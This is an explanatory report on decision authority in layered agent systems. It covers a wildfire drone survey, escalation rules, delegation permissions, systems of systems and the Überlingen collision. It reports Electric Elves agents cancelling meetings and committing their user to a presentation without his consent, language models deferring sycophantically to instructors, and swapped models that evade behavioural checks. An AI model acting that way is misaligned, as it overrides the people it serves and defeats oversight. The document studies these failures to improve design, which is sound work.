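Team theory also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. The economist Theodore Groves notes that employees far down a hierarchy may pursue aims quite different from the organisation's, particularly if its leaders lack the information to monitor them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) analyse who then controls decisions, distinguishing formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions).

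In their model, a superior and a subordinate look for a project to carry out. The superior's favourite would earn her a profit of B. The subordinate may prefer a different one, which earns her only αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1. With probability E she finds out what the projects are worth, and with probability e he does. Each can raise this probability by making more effort. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is, she approves his proposal without being able to judge it, since she might choose something worse herself. He then has real authority without formal authority. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

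- EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps formal authority
- eαB + (1 − e)EB if she delegates it

For example, let B = 100, E = 0.5, e = 0.6 and α = 0.9. She gets 77 if she keeps authority and 74 if she delegates. If effort stays the same, delegating can never benefit her, because the only change is that she loses her favourite project when both are informed. But a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate. If e rises to 0.9, delegating gives her 86. She also has less reason to investigate when she delegates, but if E falls to 0.3, she still gets 84.

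This argument for delegation is weak for most machines. A drone running a fixed route-finding program searches just as thoroughly when its leader might overrule it. The argument does apply to human staff, and it may apply to an agent that learns from rewards, if being overruled reduces the reward it can get from searching.

The distinction between formal and real authority still matters for any machine. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate gains real authority when the superior supervises many others or has to decide quickly. An operator with thirty seconds to check a plan for twelve drones may have to approve whatever the planner proposes, even though the table of decisions assigns the decision to her. Aghion and Tirole also show that a firm does best to overload its superiors somewhat, because a busy superior is less likely to discourage initiative by interfering. A fire service that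 added an approval step to catch dangerous plans would instead want the operator to have enough time to check them.

Authority also affects what the superior learns. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's may withhold information that would help the superior overrule him, though being subordinate may encourage him to share it if their aims are close. In the height example, r was a fixed property of the reports. But if the two teams belonged to rival companies, r might fall as soon as the planner gained the right to choose the heights.

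Aghion and Tirole predict that superiors will delegate a decision when it matters little to them and a lot to the subordinate, or when they can trust him with it. They note that companies usually handle advertising and union bargaining at headquarters, because these affect other divisions, but leave manufacturing and purchasing to each division. Team theory would suggest much the same split, since the decisions kept at headquarters are those with a high c.

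Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that formal authority can't really be delegated inside an organisation, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. But an engineer can build a drone that accepts no outside commands while it is avoiding an obstacle, so the team leader cannot overrule it during that manoeuvre. Whoever can rewrite the drone's software can still take this authority back before the next flight.

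Accountability is a reason for central authority even if the centre has no better information. A fire service may want the operator to decide whether to abandon the survey because she can answer for the choice afterwards. This only makes sense if she has real authority over the decision. According to Aghion and Tirole, legal specialists increasingly accept a similar idea, that a parent company is more liable for harm done by a subsidiary if it has few subsidiaries to oversee. By that reasoning, it makes little sense to blame an operator for a bad plan if she has to approve hundreds an hour.

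### When every layer knows only part

Diaconescu and colleagues treat authority as a rule for which layer prevails when layers disagree. Under a top-down scheme, the higher layer may listen to those below but has the final word. This favours coordination, but the higher layer may impose conditions that some part of the system can't sustain. Under a bottom-up scheme, the higher layer only publishes information or advice. Some smart electricity grids work this way, with each producer and consumer adjusting to the grid's frequency, which all of them affect and can measure. But the parts may serve their own interests at the expense of the whole. Under a third scheme, which they call "yoyo", the layers pass proposals and corrections up and down until they settle on a decision.

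The best level for a decision depends on the system. Top-down authority can go wrong, for example, when several customers' programs share the same computers in a data centre. Each program moves its tasks to whichever computer seems fastest, without information about what the other programs are doing. When too many tasks arrive at one computer, it slows down, and the programs may all move their tasks to another, which then slows down too.

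Diaconescu and colleagues suggest, but don't test, letting a computer object before it accepts a task. The customer's program can override a "soft no", which comes with reasons, but not a "hard no". A soft no provides local knowledge only when it is needed, so the program doesn't have to collect every detail about every computer in advance. A hard no offers more protection, but a computer could falsely claim to be full. In the survey, a drone might give a soft no to a route through light smoke, because the leader may know that the pictures are worth the risk. It should be able to give a hard no to a route that its battery cannot complete.

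Even a hierarchy without commanders can give some members more influence than others. In EPOS, a system that Diaconescu and colleagues describe for scheduling electricity use, agents form a tree and each selects one of its own possible plans. The agents at the bottom choose first, and those above choose based on the combined plans below them. The overall plan then passes back down the tree, and the process repeats. Each household can set how much comfort it will give up for the good of the grid. But a large factory at the top of the tree chooses after all the households, and its demand can create a new peak that they had no chance to plan around. If the factory were at the bottom, the households could take its demand into account from the first round.

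## How does authority move between layers while the system runs?

Because the best layer for a decision can change during a flight, some designs let decision authority move between parties while the system runs. This is called adjustable autonomy. The table of decisions and layers records who decides under normal conditions, but a designer also needs rules for moving that authority when something happens. In the wildfire survey, five events might call for a transfer:

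- A drone can't tell whether its route through the smoke is clear.
- A drone is about to do something that nobody can undo, such as landing in a clearing with too little charge to take off again.
- A drone loses its radio link.
- A team leader's program crashes.
- A drone receives two orders that contradict each other.

Decisions usually move up the hierarchy when they involve uncertainty or irreversible steps, and down or sideways when links are lost or leaders fail. Contradictory orders often result from an earlier transfer of authority that only some of the agents heard about.

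### When is it worth asking a superior?

Escalation means passing a decision up to a higher layer or a person. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe several early rules for it. In some designs, the agent gave up control whenever it was very uncertain, and in others, whenever an error could do serious harm. A rule based only on uncertainty can waste the superior's time. For example, a drone may be quite unsure which of two paths is shorter, but the choice hardly matters if both are safe and short. A more careful rule compares the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from asking.

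Suppose an agent makes the right choice 90% of the time and its supervisor 98% of the time. A wrong choice costs 100, the supervisor takes five minutes to answer, and each minute of delay costs w. The expected costs are:

- acting alone: 0.10 × 100 = 10
- asking: 0.02 × 100 + 5w = 2 + 5w

Asking is therefore better only if the loss from a minute's delay is less than 1.6. A drone should probably ask when the fire won't reach the ground below it for hours, and decide for itself when it is just ahead of the flames.

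*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a general rule for when a junior language-model agent should escalate its task to a senior one. At the last step of the task, the junior agent should escalate if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior agent's chance of being right, γ is the cost of escalating and L is the cost of an error. In an example where q is 0.98, L is 100 and escalating takes five minutes, a delay cost of 1 a minute gives a threshold of 0.98 − 5/100 = 0.93, so an agent that is right 90% of the time should escalate. At 2 a minute, the threshold falls to 0.88 and the same agent should act on its own. The threshold is higher earlier in a task because escalating also saves the junior agent the cost of its remaining steps. If those steps would cost 3, the threshold at 2 a minute rises to 0.91 and the agent should escalate.

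*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a simpler threshold of one minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. The two formulas agree at the last step if the cost of escalating includes the supervisor's mistakes.

Irreversible steps matter in this calculation because they increase the loss from an error. If a wrong choice would destroy the drone, a loss of 1,000, asking is worthwhile as long as the loss from delay is below 16 a minute. If the drone could turn round and try another path, the loss from a wrong choice might be only 10, and the limit would fall to 0.16 a minute.

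The rule assumes that the supervisor is free. If all twelve drones ask at once and each answer takes five minutes, the last drone waits an hour. Suppose the supervisor's better judgement adds 8 points to the value of a drone's decision, and each minute of waiting subtracts 1. The first drone in the queue waits five minutes and gains 3 points overall, but the second waits ten and loses 2, so only one of the twelve should ask. If the drones apply the rule separately, they will all ask unless they receive information about the queue.

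The agent also has to estimate its own reliability. With the same delay cost, an agent that thinks it is 95% likely to be right will act alone. If it is actually right only 80% of the time, acting has an expected cost of 20, while asking would have cost 7. Even an accurate average can mislead it. A drone that is right 90% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time in clear air and only 50% of the time in smoke, and should then ask only in smoke.

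*Act or Escalate?* tests language models for two separate faults, misjudging their own accuracy and using the wrong threshold for escalating. One test measures how often a model escalates when it has only its prior belief about its accuracy. The other varies the accuracy level to find the point at which the model escalates half the time. If an error is ten times as bad as escalating, that point should be 90% accuracy.

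### What if nobody answers?

The calculation also assumes that an answer will come. Scerri and colleagues saw what happens when none does in Electric Elves, a system that assisted their own research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. Its hardest judgment was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually had better information but wasn't always near a computer.

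An early version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday decided by itself. Several things went badly wrong:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
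- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after the time limit.

The time limit ended the waiting, but it returned the decision to an agent that had no more information than when it had asked. The repeated delays came instead from a rule that Friday had learned and was applying correctly, but that didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

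Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of transfers that can also include changes to the team's arrangements to buy time. In their notation, H means the human has control, A means the agent decides, and D means the agent changes the arrangements. The failed rule was H(5)A. Under HDHA, Friday would ask the user, postpone the meeting if no answer came, wait again, and decide alone only as a last resort. In the survey, a drone unsure about a smoky path could ask its leader and photograph the far end of its strip while it waited.

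Strategies are compared by their average value of EQ(t) − W(t) over the times at which an answer might arrive. EQ(t) is the expected quality of a decision made at time t by whoever has control, and W(t) is what the team has lost by waiting until then. A D action causes a loss of its own but reduces the losses from waiting afterwards.

According to this model, an agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of the user's better judgement. If losses from delay grow at a steady rate and an answer is equally likely at every moment, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely, because its prospects never get worse. A time limit makes sense only if those losses accelerate or an answer becomes less likely. Extra time helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because it makes little difference if the user is almost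 certain to reply soon or can't be reached.

No strategy was best in every case. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave a value of 14.8 if Friday decided alone, 41.9 if it asked first and decided later, and −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely. For a large meeting that the user would attend only passively, asking someone away from the department had the same value as deciding at once (14.6), and adding a postponement reduced the value to 7.7.

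The improved Friday planned ahead with a model of 2,800 possible situations for each meeting, and could postpone a meeting at most three times. Users could add their own rules, such as not moving meetings to lunchtime. Ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. The improved Friday never repeated any of the four mistakes. This is encouraging, but the users were the developers' own research group, and the only comparison was with the failed version. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

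In simulations with randomly chosen groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers, the best strategy involved more than one transfer in 70% of cases. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, a simpler strategy was usually best: hand the decision to the most competent party and wait. Scerri and colleagues replaced the planning software with three lines of code for choosing a speaker for the research meeting, because conditions hardly varied when Friday had to make that decision.

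### Lost links and failed leaders

A drone that has lost its link can't receive instructions, so the designer has to choose its response beforehand. According to the US National Interagency Fire Center's *UASP Interagency Aviation Mishap Response Plan Insert*, an approved wildfire drone returns to a chosen launch and recovery zone if it loses contact with its control station or its battery runs low. If it fails to do so, the crew treats the situation as an emergency. They report the drone's height, direction and battery life to nearby aircraft and people on the ground, clear the airspace and suspend air operations in the area.

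The rule leaves the drone very little choice. The drone might produce a better map by finishing its strip, but a helicopter pilot can avoid it more easily if she knows where it will go. If the transmitter at the command post fails, all twelve drones lose contact together and head for the same zone, so the rule also needs to give each one its own height or arrival time.

A drone stops receiving orders if its radio breaks or its leader fails. If it still receives signals from its neighbours, the leader has probably failed, and another agent should take over as leader. If it receives nothing at all, its own radio is more likely to be at fault, and it should fly home. The designer must decide how long a drone should go without orders before either response begins. With a short limit, the team will sometimes replace a leader that is merely slow, while a long one may leave the other drones with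 nothing to do.

Appointing a replacement leader, such as the nearest robot in the swarms of Zhu and colleagues, can lead to conflicting orders if the old leader was only out of contact and later returns. One remedy is to number the appointments, so that each drone obeys the leader with the highest number it has heard of. A drone that missed the change will still follow the old leader, but the planner can correct this once it regains contact, since both leaders answer to it. When conflicting orders come from different organisations, there may be no common superior to choose between them.

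The group could also change its structure instead of replacing the leader. In *Concepts for Autonomous Command and Control*, Escobar and McDonnell propose that groups of unmanned vehicles switch between central command, local leaders and fully distributed control as conditions change. They suggest the number of vehicles as one possible trigger, but they don't specify which conditions should trigger a switch or at what thresholds, and they report no experiments.

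### What an agent hands over with a task

Systems of software agents need similar rules for a worker that stops responding. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest naming a backup agent in advance. The superior can reassign a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible, but if the task is critical and irreversible, the superior should stop the work or escalate to a person. They also recommend a waiting period or fees to discourage frequent reassignment, because a task might otherwise pass back and forth between two barely suitable workers. They base the proposal on research into human organisations and on existing software protocols, and have not tested it experimentally.

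On one account, delegation involves more than splitting up a task. The receiving agent also needs the authority to do its part, responsibility for it, a role with clear boundaries and an understanding of what the task is for. Both parties must also agree on who answers for the outcome and have some basis for trusting each other.

How much an agent can safely hand over depends partly on whether anyone can undo the work. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. It also depends on how easily the superior can check the result (verifiability). A team leader can tell from a picture's coordinates whether a drone photographed the right strip, but it can't easily check a report that nobody is left in the area. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task further until somebody can check each part. This works well for software with automatic tests, but it would help less with the search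 for people, because dividing the area into a hundred squares would produce a hundred reports that are just as hard to check.

Another difficulty is the authority gradient, a term from aviation for a gap in rank, experience or ability that hinders communication. A superior may give an incomplete order because it wrongly assumes the subordinate can fill in the rest. The subordinate may notice a problem and not mention it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that language models could behave this way because they tend to agree with whoever instructs them, whether a person or another agent.

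Yet they also recommend a steeper authority gradient for irreversible tasks, where an unspoken objection could do the most damage. A designer can reduce this conflict by separating the right to object from the right to decide. For example, a drone ordered to land in a clearing might have to report any doubts first, and the leader might have to respond to them before the drone obeyed.

Some subordinates have no doubts to report because they don't question their instructions. Tomašev and colleagues call the range of instructions that an agent carries out this way its "zone of indifference". They say that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI systems, so a model complies with anything that doesn't clearly break a rule. In a long chain of agents, a misunderstanding can then pass from one to the next.

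Suppose the operator tells the planner to "check the northern road" because she wants to know whether people can escape along it. The planner thinks she wants to know whether there is fire near the road and sends that task to a team leader. The leader orders a drone to fly along the road with its heat camera. The drone finds no fire, the leader reports that the road is clear, and the operator sends people down a road blocked by fallen trees. Every order was harmless and possible to carry out, so no agent had a reason to refuse. The planner was best placed to notice the problem because it was the only agent that had received the operator's actual words.

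Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an ambiguous instruction even when it breaks no rule, but they recognise that too many such questions can make people complacent. These questions are also escalations, so each should be worth the supervisor's time.

They also propose liability firebreaks to stop responsibility from getting lost in a long chain. At set points, an agent would have to accept full liability for everything done further down, or stop and ask a person to renew its authority. It is unclear how a program could accept liability by itself. If only people can bear responsibility, the program's owner would have to accept it and would presumably want to know what the other agents in the chain were allowed to do.

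### Permissions that can only narrow

One way to limit a chain of agents is to let each one pass on only part of its own authority. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat each delegation as a contract with a scope and conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement to run on secure hardware. The scope must become narrower along the chain. In the survey, a chain of permissions might look like this:

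| Who grants it to whom | What it covers | What it allows | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator to planner | Twelve drones over the whole survey area | Flying, taking pictures and sharing maps with fire crews | 18:00 |
| Planner to northern team leader | Four drones over the northern sector | Flying and taking pictures | 17:30 |
| Team leader to drone | One drone over one strip | Flying and taking pictures | 17:10 |
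| Drone to image program | Pictures of that strip | Reading the pictures | 17:05 |

The team leader can't send a drone into the eastern sector or let it work until 17:45, because the leader doesn't have that authority itself. This holds even if the leader has a software fault or acts on a forged message. An attacker who took over the image program could read the pictures of one strip but couldn't steer a drone.

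Suppose a rescue helicopter needs the northern sector at 16:50. The operator withdraws the planner's authority over that sector, which also invalidates the permissions that depend on it. Ibrahim and Li contrast this with OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting one program act in another on a user's behalf. An OAuth token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, and a chain of agents would need several nested tokens. Ibrahim and Li's system checks the chain of delegations when an agent tries to act, so it can account for a change made a moment earlier.

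Tomašev and colleagues describe tokens that each agent can restrict further before passing them on, and suggest cancelling permissions automatically when an agent behaves suspiciously. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes cryptographically tying an agent's time-limited authority to a person who is accountable for its actions.

Ibrahim and Li support their design with formal proofs and with measurements of how much it slows down access checks in large synthetic models. These are good reasons to think that software can enforce such rules, but neither tests the design in the field. Narrow permissions also don't prevent misunderstandings. The flight along the northern road, for example, could have stayed within every permission in its chain.

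Revocation can fail when radio links are unreliable, because a drone that has lost contact won't receive the message. An expiry time works without a link, since the drone needs only a clock. The leader could issue permissions that last five minutes and renew them every minute, so that a drone out of contact would stop surveying within five minutes. A shorter period would stop it sooner, but would also let briefer link failures interrupt the survey. The permission to avoid obstacles and fly home should not expire with the rest, because the drone will still be flying when its other permissions run out.

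## What changes when the components have owners of their own?

The operator in the wildfire survey can withdraw a drone's permissions because the fire service owns every machine. Suppose instead that the survey's eastern team, a leader and four drones, is on loan from an electricity company that normally uses them to inspect power lines. The fire service can ask the team to photograph a sector, but the company can recall it at any time. The company also chooses the drones' software and may care more about its pylons than about mapping the fire.

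### Two tests for a system of systems

Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, proposed two tests for distinguishing a system of systems from an ordinary system with many parts:

- **Operational independence:** the components could still do useful work if someone took the whole apart.
- **Managerial independence:** the components not only could but do operate for purposes of their own, under separate management.

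The eastern team passes both tests because it inspects power lines whether or not there is a fire. The fire service's own teams might pass the first, since each could map a small fire alone, but they fail the second because one organisation buys and runs them all for the same purpose.

Whether something is a system of systems depends on how independent its components are, not on its size or the distance between them. In Maier's example of an air defence network, the radars and missile batteries of a single warship can form a system of systems if they retain some independent command. But a network spread over hundreds of square miles is an ordinary system if one authority runs it and has removed every spare capability that would let its parts work alone.

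The International Space Station is a borderline case. When Maier wrote, several national space agencies were developing its components with considerable independence, but few of those components could do anything useful alone. None could stay in orbit without one Russian component, and NASA, which was integrating the station, had little power to make the Russian agency deliver on time. Maier attributes some of the project's problems to this mixture of independent agencies and interdependent components. Partners who can't control one another need duplicates of essential functions, such as a second means of propulsion, while a single owner can save money by building each function once.

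Maier therefore argues that a system of systems always costs more than a system built only for the joint purpose. This comparison assumes that somebody pays for everything from the start. The fire service may still find it much cheaper to borrow drones the electricity company already owns than to buy its own.

### Four degrees of central authority

Maier described directed, collaborative and virtual systems of systems, and Dahmann and Baldwin added the acknowledged type in 2008. IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* distinguishes the four by their degree of central authority. Here is how the eastern team might take part in each:

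| Type | Central authority | The eastern team's part in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Manages the whole for set purposes, although the components can work alone | The company puts its drones under the operator's orders for the day |
| Acknowledged | Has recognised objectives but limited authority | A coordinator sets the objectives, and the company decides whether to adapt its drones |
| Collaborative | Can coordinate but not compel | The company and the fire service agree on each sector |
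| Virtual | None, and no agreed purpose | The company publishes its pictures online, and the fire service uses any that help |

Maier's examples are air defence networks for the directed type, the Internet for the collaborative type, and the World Wide Web and national economies for the virtual type.

The types also differ in who can require design changes. According to SEBoK's *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, the owner of a directed system may have the authority and money to make component owners change their designs. In acknowledged and collaborative systems, the component owners decide whether to make changes. The coordinator of an acknowledged system has official objectives, but may have no more power to redesign a drone than the coordinator of a collaborative system, who relies entirely on goodwill.

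A system can change type over time. The Internet began as a directed system under a US government research agency and became collaborative as central control weakened. Maier warns that designers who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will count on cooperation that may not come. Designers of a directed system can, to some extent, require a component to act against its own interest. In a collaborative system, if the mission planner sent the eastern drones through heavy smoke to save time for the other teams, the company might take them home.

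### Why a designer's level may not last

Suppose the table of decisions gives the planner authority to divide the ground and gives the eastern leader authority over its drones' routes. If the company then recalls the eastern team to check a fallen power line, the planner loses its authority over those drones, even though nobody has changed its software or its grade on any autonomy scale.

The company might instead install an update that lets each drone plan its own route. This would raise the drones' grade on the Air Force scale. The fire service might not know about the change, and its tests of the old version would no longer be reliable. Or the company could keep the software and tell the leader to photograph pylons first, which would change the leader's goal but not its level of autonomy.

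*Systems Engineering of Autonomy* (Woudenberg, 2020) describes a Lockheed Martin method for grading the machines in a system of systems from 1 (manual) to 10 (fully autonomous). In the method's diagrams, a solid arrow connects machines under common command, and a dashed arrow connects machines that may share information but can't influence each other's orders. For the eastern team, the type of arrow would be more informative than the number, but either could be out of date an hour later.

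A table of decisions for such a system should therefore name the layers and, for every borrowed component, record the owner, the software version the entry covers, the purposes the owner has agreed to, and how much notice the owner must give before withdrawing.

### What can replace command?

Maier argues that when components are highly independent, a central designer can design only the interfaces between them. On the Internet, the main standard defines the form of a data packet and its address. Each router chooses where to forward packets based on its own estimate of the network's state, which may be incomplete or differ from its neighbours' estimates. This independence lets people add new services without permission from the network's designers. Early internet telephony was one such service. Unlike the centrally controlled telephone network, it couldn't guarantee call quality, because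 the underlying internet standards didn't.

Designers must also decide what to leave out of a standard. Maier's example is the MPEG group's video standard, which specifies how to decompress a video but not how to compress it. Every player can therefore read every recording, while companies still compete to make better compressors. This probably made them more willing to take part. A standard for the survey could similarly leave route planning to each owner but define how every drone reports its position. Otherwise, one company might measure height from the ground and another from sea level, and two drones on a collision course could report different heights.

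A standard makes cooperation possible, but the owners also need a reason to cooperate. Maier's condition is that each participant must do better by taking part than by working alone. Suppose the eastern team's help is worth 20 to the fire service and 3 to the company, whose drones would otherwise do inspections worth 5. Cooperation produces a net gain of 18, but the company loses 2, so it will join only if the fire service pays it at least that much. If a storm raises the value of the inspections to 30, the company will need a payment of at least 27 to stay. That is more than the 20 its help is worth to the fire service, so the drones are worth more overall doing inspections.

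A contract can make the company's behaviour more predictable, for instance by requiring thirty minutes' notice before it withdraws. But if the company breaks the contract, a court can only award compensation later, and the fire service would still be missing four drones. Maier recommends designing the whole system to remain useful when a component leaves. The planner could, for example, have each team finish a usable map of its own sector before adding detail.

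Participants can also exclude those who break the rules. Large Internet providers do this by refusing to carry traffic from sites that misbehave. Maier considers the Internet weak in this respect, because its routing methods rely on participants' good intentions and are vulnerable to deliberate misuse.

All these arrangements take time to work. If two organisations give a component opposite instructions seconds before a collision, the component needs a precedence rule, which is an advance agreement about whose instruction prevails.

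### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on paths that crossed at right angles. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists Bashkirian Airlines as the Tupolev's operator and DHL as the Boeing's. The Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing carried two pilots. A Swiss control centre in Zurich was responsible for the airspace under an agreement with Germany.

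Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, explains that TCAS works without ground equipment. It obtains the heights and positions of nearby aircraft by radio and recalculates every second how soon they will be closest. At the height of these flights, it warns the crew about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. The pilots must carry out the manoeuvres themselves.

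In Zurich, one controller was handling all the traffic while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was working with two screens and two radio frequencies. Because of maintenance work, he had no visual conflict alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone system was also off, and he lost time trying to call Friedrichshafen airport on a faulty backup line about a delayed Airbus. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by telephone.

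To keep the aircraft the required distance apart, the Zurich controller would have had to order a descent at least 103 seconds before the collision. He gave the order a minute too late:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | Has not yet acted on the conflict |
| 43 | Receives the controller's order | Continues level | Orders the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
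| 36 | Starts to descend as TCAS issues a "climb" advisory | TCAS issues a "descend" advisory, which the pilot follows | Finishes giving the order |
| 29 | Continues down | Continues down | Repeats the order, then gives the wrong direction for the Boeing |
| 22 | Continues down | TCAS calls for a faster descent, and the pilot complies | Is unaware of the Boeing's descent |
| 13 | Continues down | Crew reports a TCAS descent by radio | Is dealing with the Airbus and misses the report |
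| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb, but the aircraft continues down | Continues down | Is still dealing with the Airbus |
| 0 | Collides with the Boeing at 34,890 feet | Collides with the Tupolev | Does not yet know |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. When the advisory became stronger, the copilot mentioned it again, but nobody acted on it. BFU judges that he wasn't assertive enough to make the instructor reconsider, which is the danger of a steep authority gradient. It also finds the instructor's decision understandable from his point of view, because the controller had given his order first, sounded urgent and then repeated it.

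The controller did not know that TCAS had issued advisories. His radar picture refreshed every twelve seconds, so it did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. TCAS could have reversed its advisories only if the two aircraft had been more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. It never did, because they were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart.

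Either authority could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The controller's last instruction to the Boeing required it to stay level. If it had, the Tupolev, which had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, would have passed below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. Instead, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

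The two crews had different rules. The Boeing operator's manual required pilots to respond to an advisory immediately unless they could see the other aircraft and were certain they didn't need to change course. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but also described keeping a lookout and correctly following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, although it required pilots to follow advisories promptly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures, which sat above all of these, left pilots free to use their own judgement and didn't clearly cover contradictory instructions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that this ambiguity led national regulators and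 equipment manufacturers to interpret the procedures differently.

BFU lists the contradictory rules as one of several causes, along with the late order, the Tupolev's descent against the advisory and the staffing in Zurich. A clear rule of precedence might have saved both aircraft, although it would not have made the controller notice the conflict sooner. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), which was in preparation when the aircraft collided, describes an earlier event in which a controller's avoiding instruction was the opposite of a TCAS advisory.

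### What the precedence rule settles

In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it. In 2004, BFU added that the rules should be uniform and unambiguous, and that pilots should respond to an advisory at once unless this would endanger the aircraft, and never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on a website for pilots, ICAO now agrees that TCAS advisories take priority over controllers.

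Putting TCAS first makes sense because it issues an advisory only when other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed or come too late. It also has newer information than the controller and coordinates the movements of both aircraft, whereas the Zurich controller had instructed only one of them. The BFU argues that pilots at this stage have no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

TCAS overrides the controller only on climbing and descending, and usually for less than a minute. The controller decides routes and altitudes until TCAS issues an advisory, and the crew returns to the controller's instructions after the conflict ends.

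The rule doesn't ensure that the controller finds out about the change. Under ICAO's procedures, a controller must stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports an advisory, but the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after it appeared, and the controller missed the report. The BFU therefore recommended that ICAO develop a way to transmit advisories to the ground automatically.

The rule does not guarantee obedience either. According to a news summary that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern in June 2011. One crew had followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. A precedence rule protects an organisation only if the others follow it too. The Boeing's pilots did what BFU would later recommend to everyone, but they died because the other crew did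 not.

### Software agents that work for different firms

Software agents from different firms can also form a system of systems. Suppose the fire service's planner buys forecasts from a weather firm's agent and borrows drones through the electricity company's agent. Each agent also works for its own firm's purposes, so the group passes both of Maier's tests.

The arrangement's type depends on the agreement between the firms rather than on how capable their agents are. It is close to the acknowledged type if the firms recognise common objectives and give the fire service limited authority to pursue them. It is collaborative if they agree on a purpose and message formats but cooperate only when it suits them. An open market in which anyone's agent may trade is virtual. The directed type requires a firm to put its agent under another firm's orders, which the firm may be reluctant to do if that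 agent also handles the firm's customers and money.

Ramil and colleagues address the open market, where the parties distrust one another, share no central registrar and can copy an agent at almost no cost. Their framework ties an agent's authority to a responsible person and gives each agent an identifier that it can prove is its own. It also records a fingerprint of the agent's model and checks whether its later behaviour still matches. These checks could help detect unannounced upgrades, in which a firm secretly replaces the model behind its agent. But the proofs rest on explicit assumptions, and a replacement that behaves normally during the checks might be hard to detect in practice.

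Ramil and colleagues compare their framework with other recent proposals. One provides a naming service for finding agents and a way to revoke access across protocols, but relies on outside organisations to vouch for an agent's abilities. Another, the LOKA Protocol, gives agents a common identity system and settles disputes by vote. Ramil and colleagues object that voting comes too late in financial markets, where one malicious decision can empty a pool of funds instantly. They prefer to attach collateral to an agent's actions in advance, which gives the agent's owner a reason to be careful but doesn't determine which of two conflicting instructions the agent should follow.

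These proposals mainly specify how to establish who an agent is, who is responsible for it, what it may do and when its permission ends. An agent needs this information to reject a forged order, but such information would not have helped the Tupolev's crew, who received two conflicting instructions, both from legitimate sources.

The eastern drones could face the same problem if the fire service's agent ordered them to climb out of a helicopter's way while the company's agent ordered them to descend to inspect a line. Both agents would have valid permissions, and they would have no common superior for the drones to ask. The firms could agree beforehand that a collision warning overrides both agents' altitude orders until the helicopter has passed, and that the drones must notify both agents automatically.

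## Do hierarchies of agents outperform flat groups?

Several research groups have tested whether groups of agents built on language models work better with one agent in charge. In the largest comparison, an orchestrator with workers did better than a flat group on some tasks and worse on others, and a single agent working alone often did about as well as either.

### Five arrangements and six kinds of task

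That comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They published it in December 2025 with 180 configurations and expanded it to 260 in 2026. Each configuration is one language model in one arrangement on one set of test tasks. The five arrangements were:

- one agent that does the whole task
- three independent agents whose answers a final step joins together without comparing them
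- a flat group of three agents that debate for three rounds to reach a consensus
- an orchestrator that divides the task among three workers and checks their results, for up to five rounds
- a mixed arrangement, with an orchestrator in charge and some direct messages between workers

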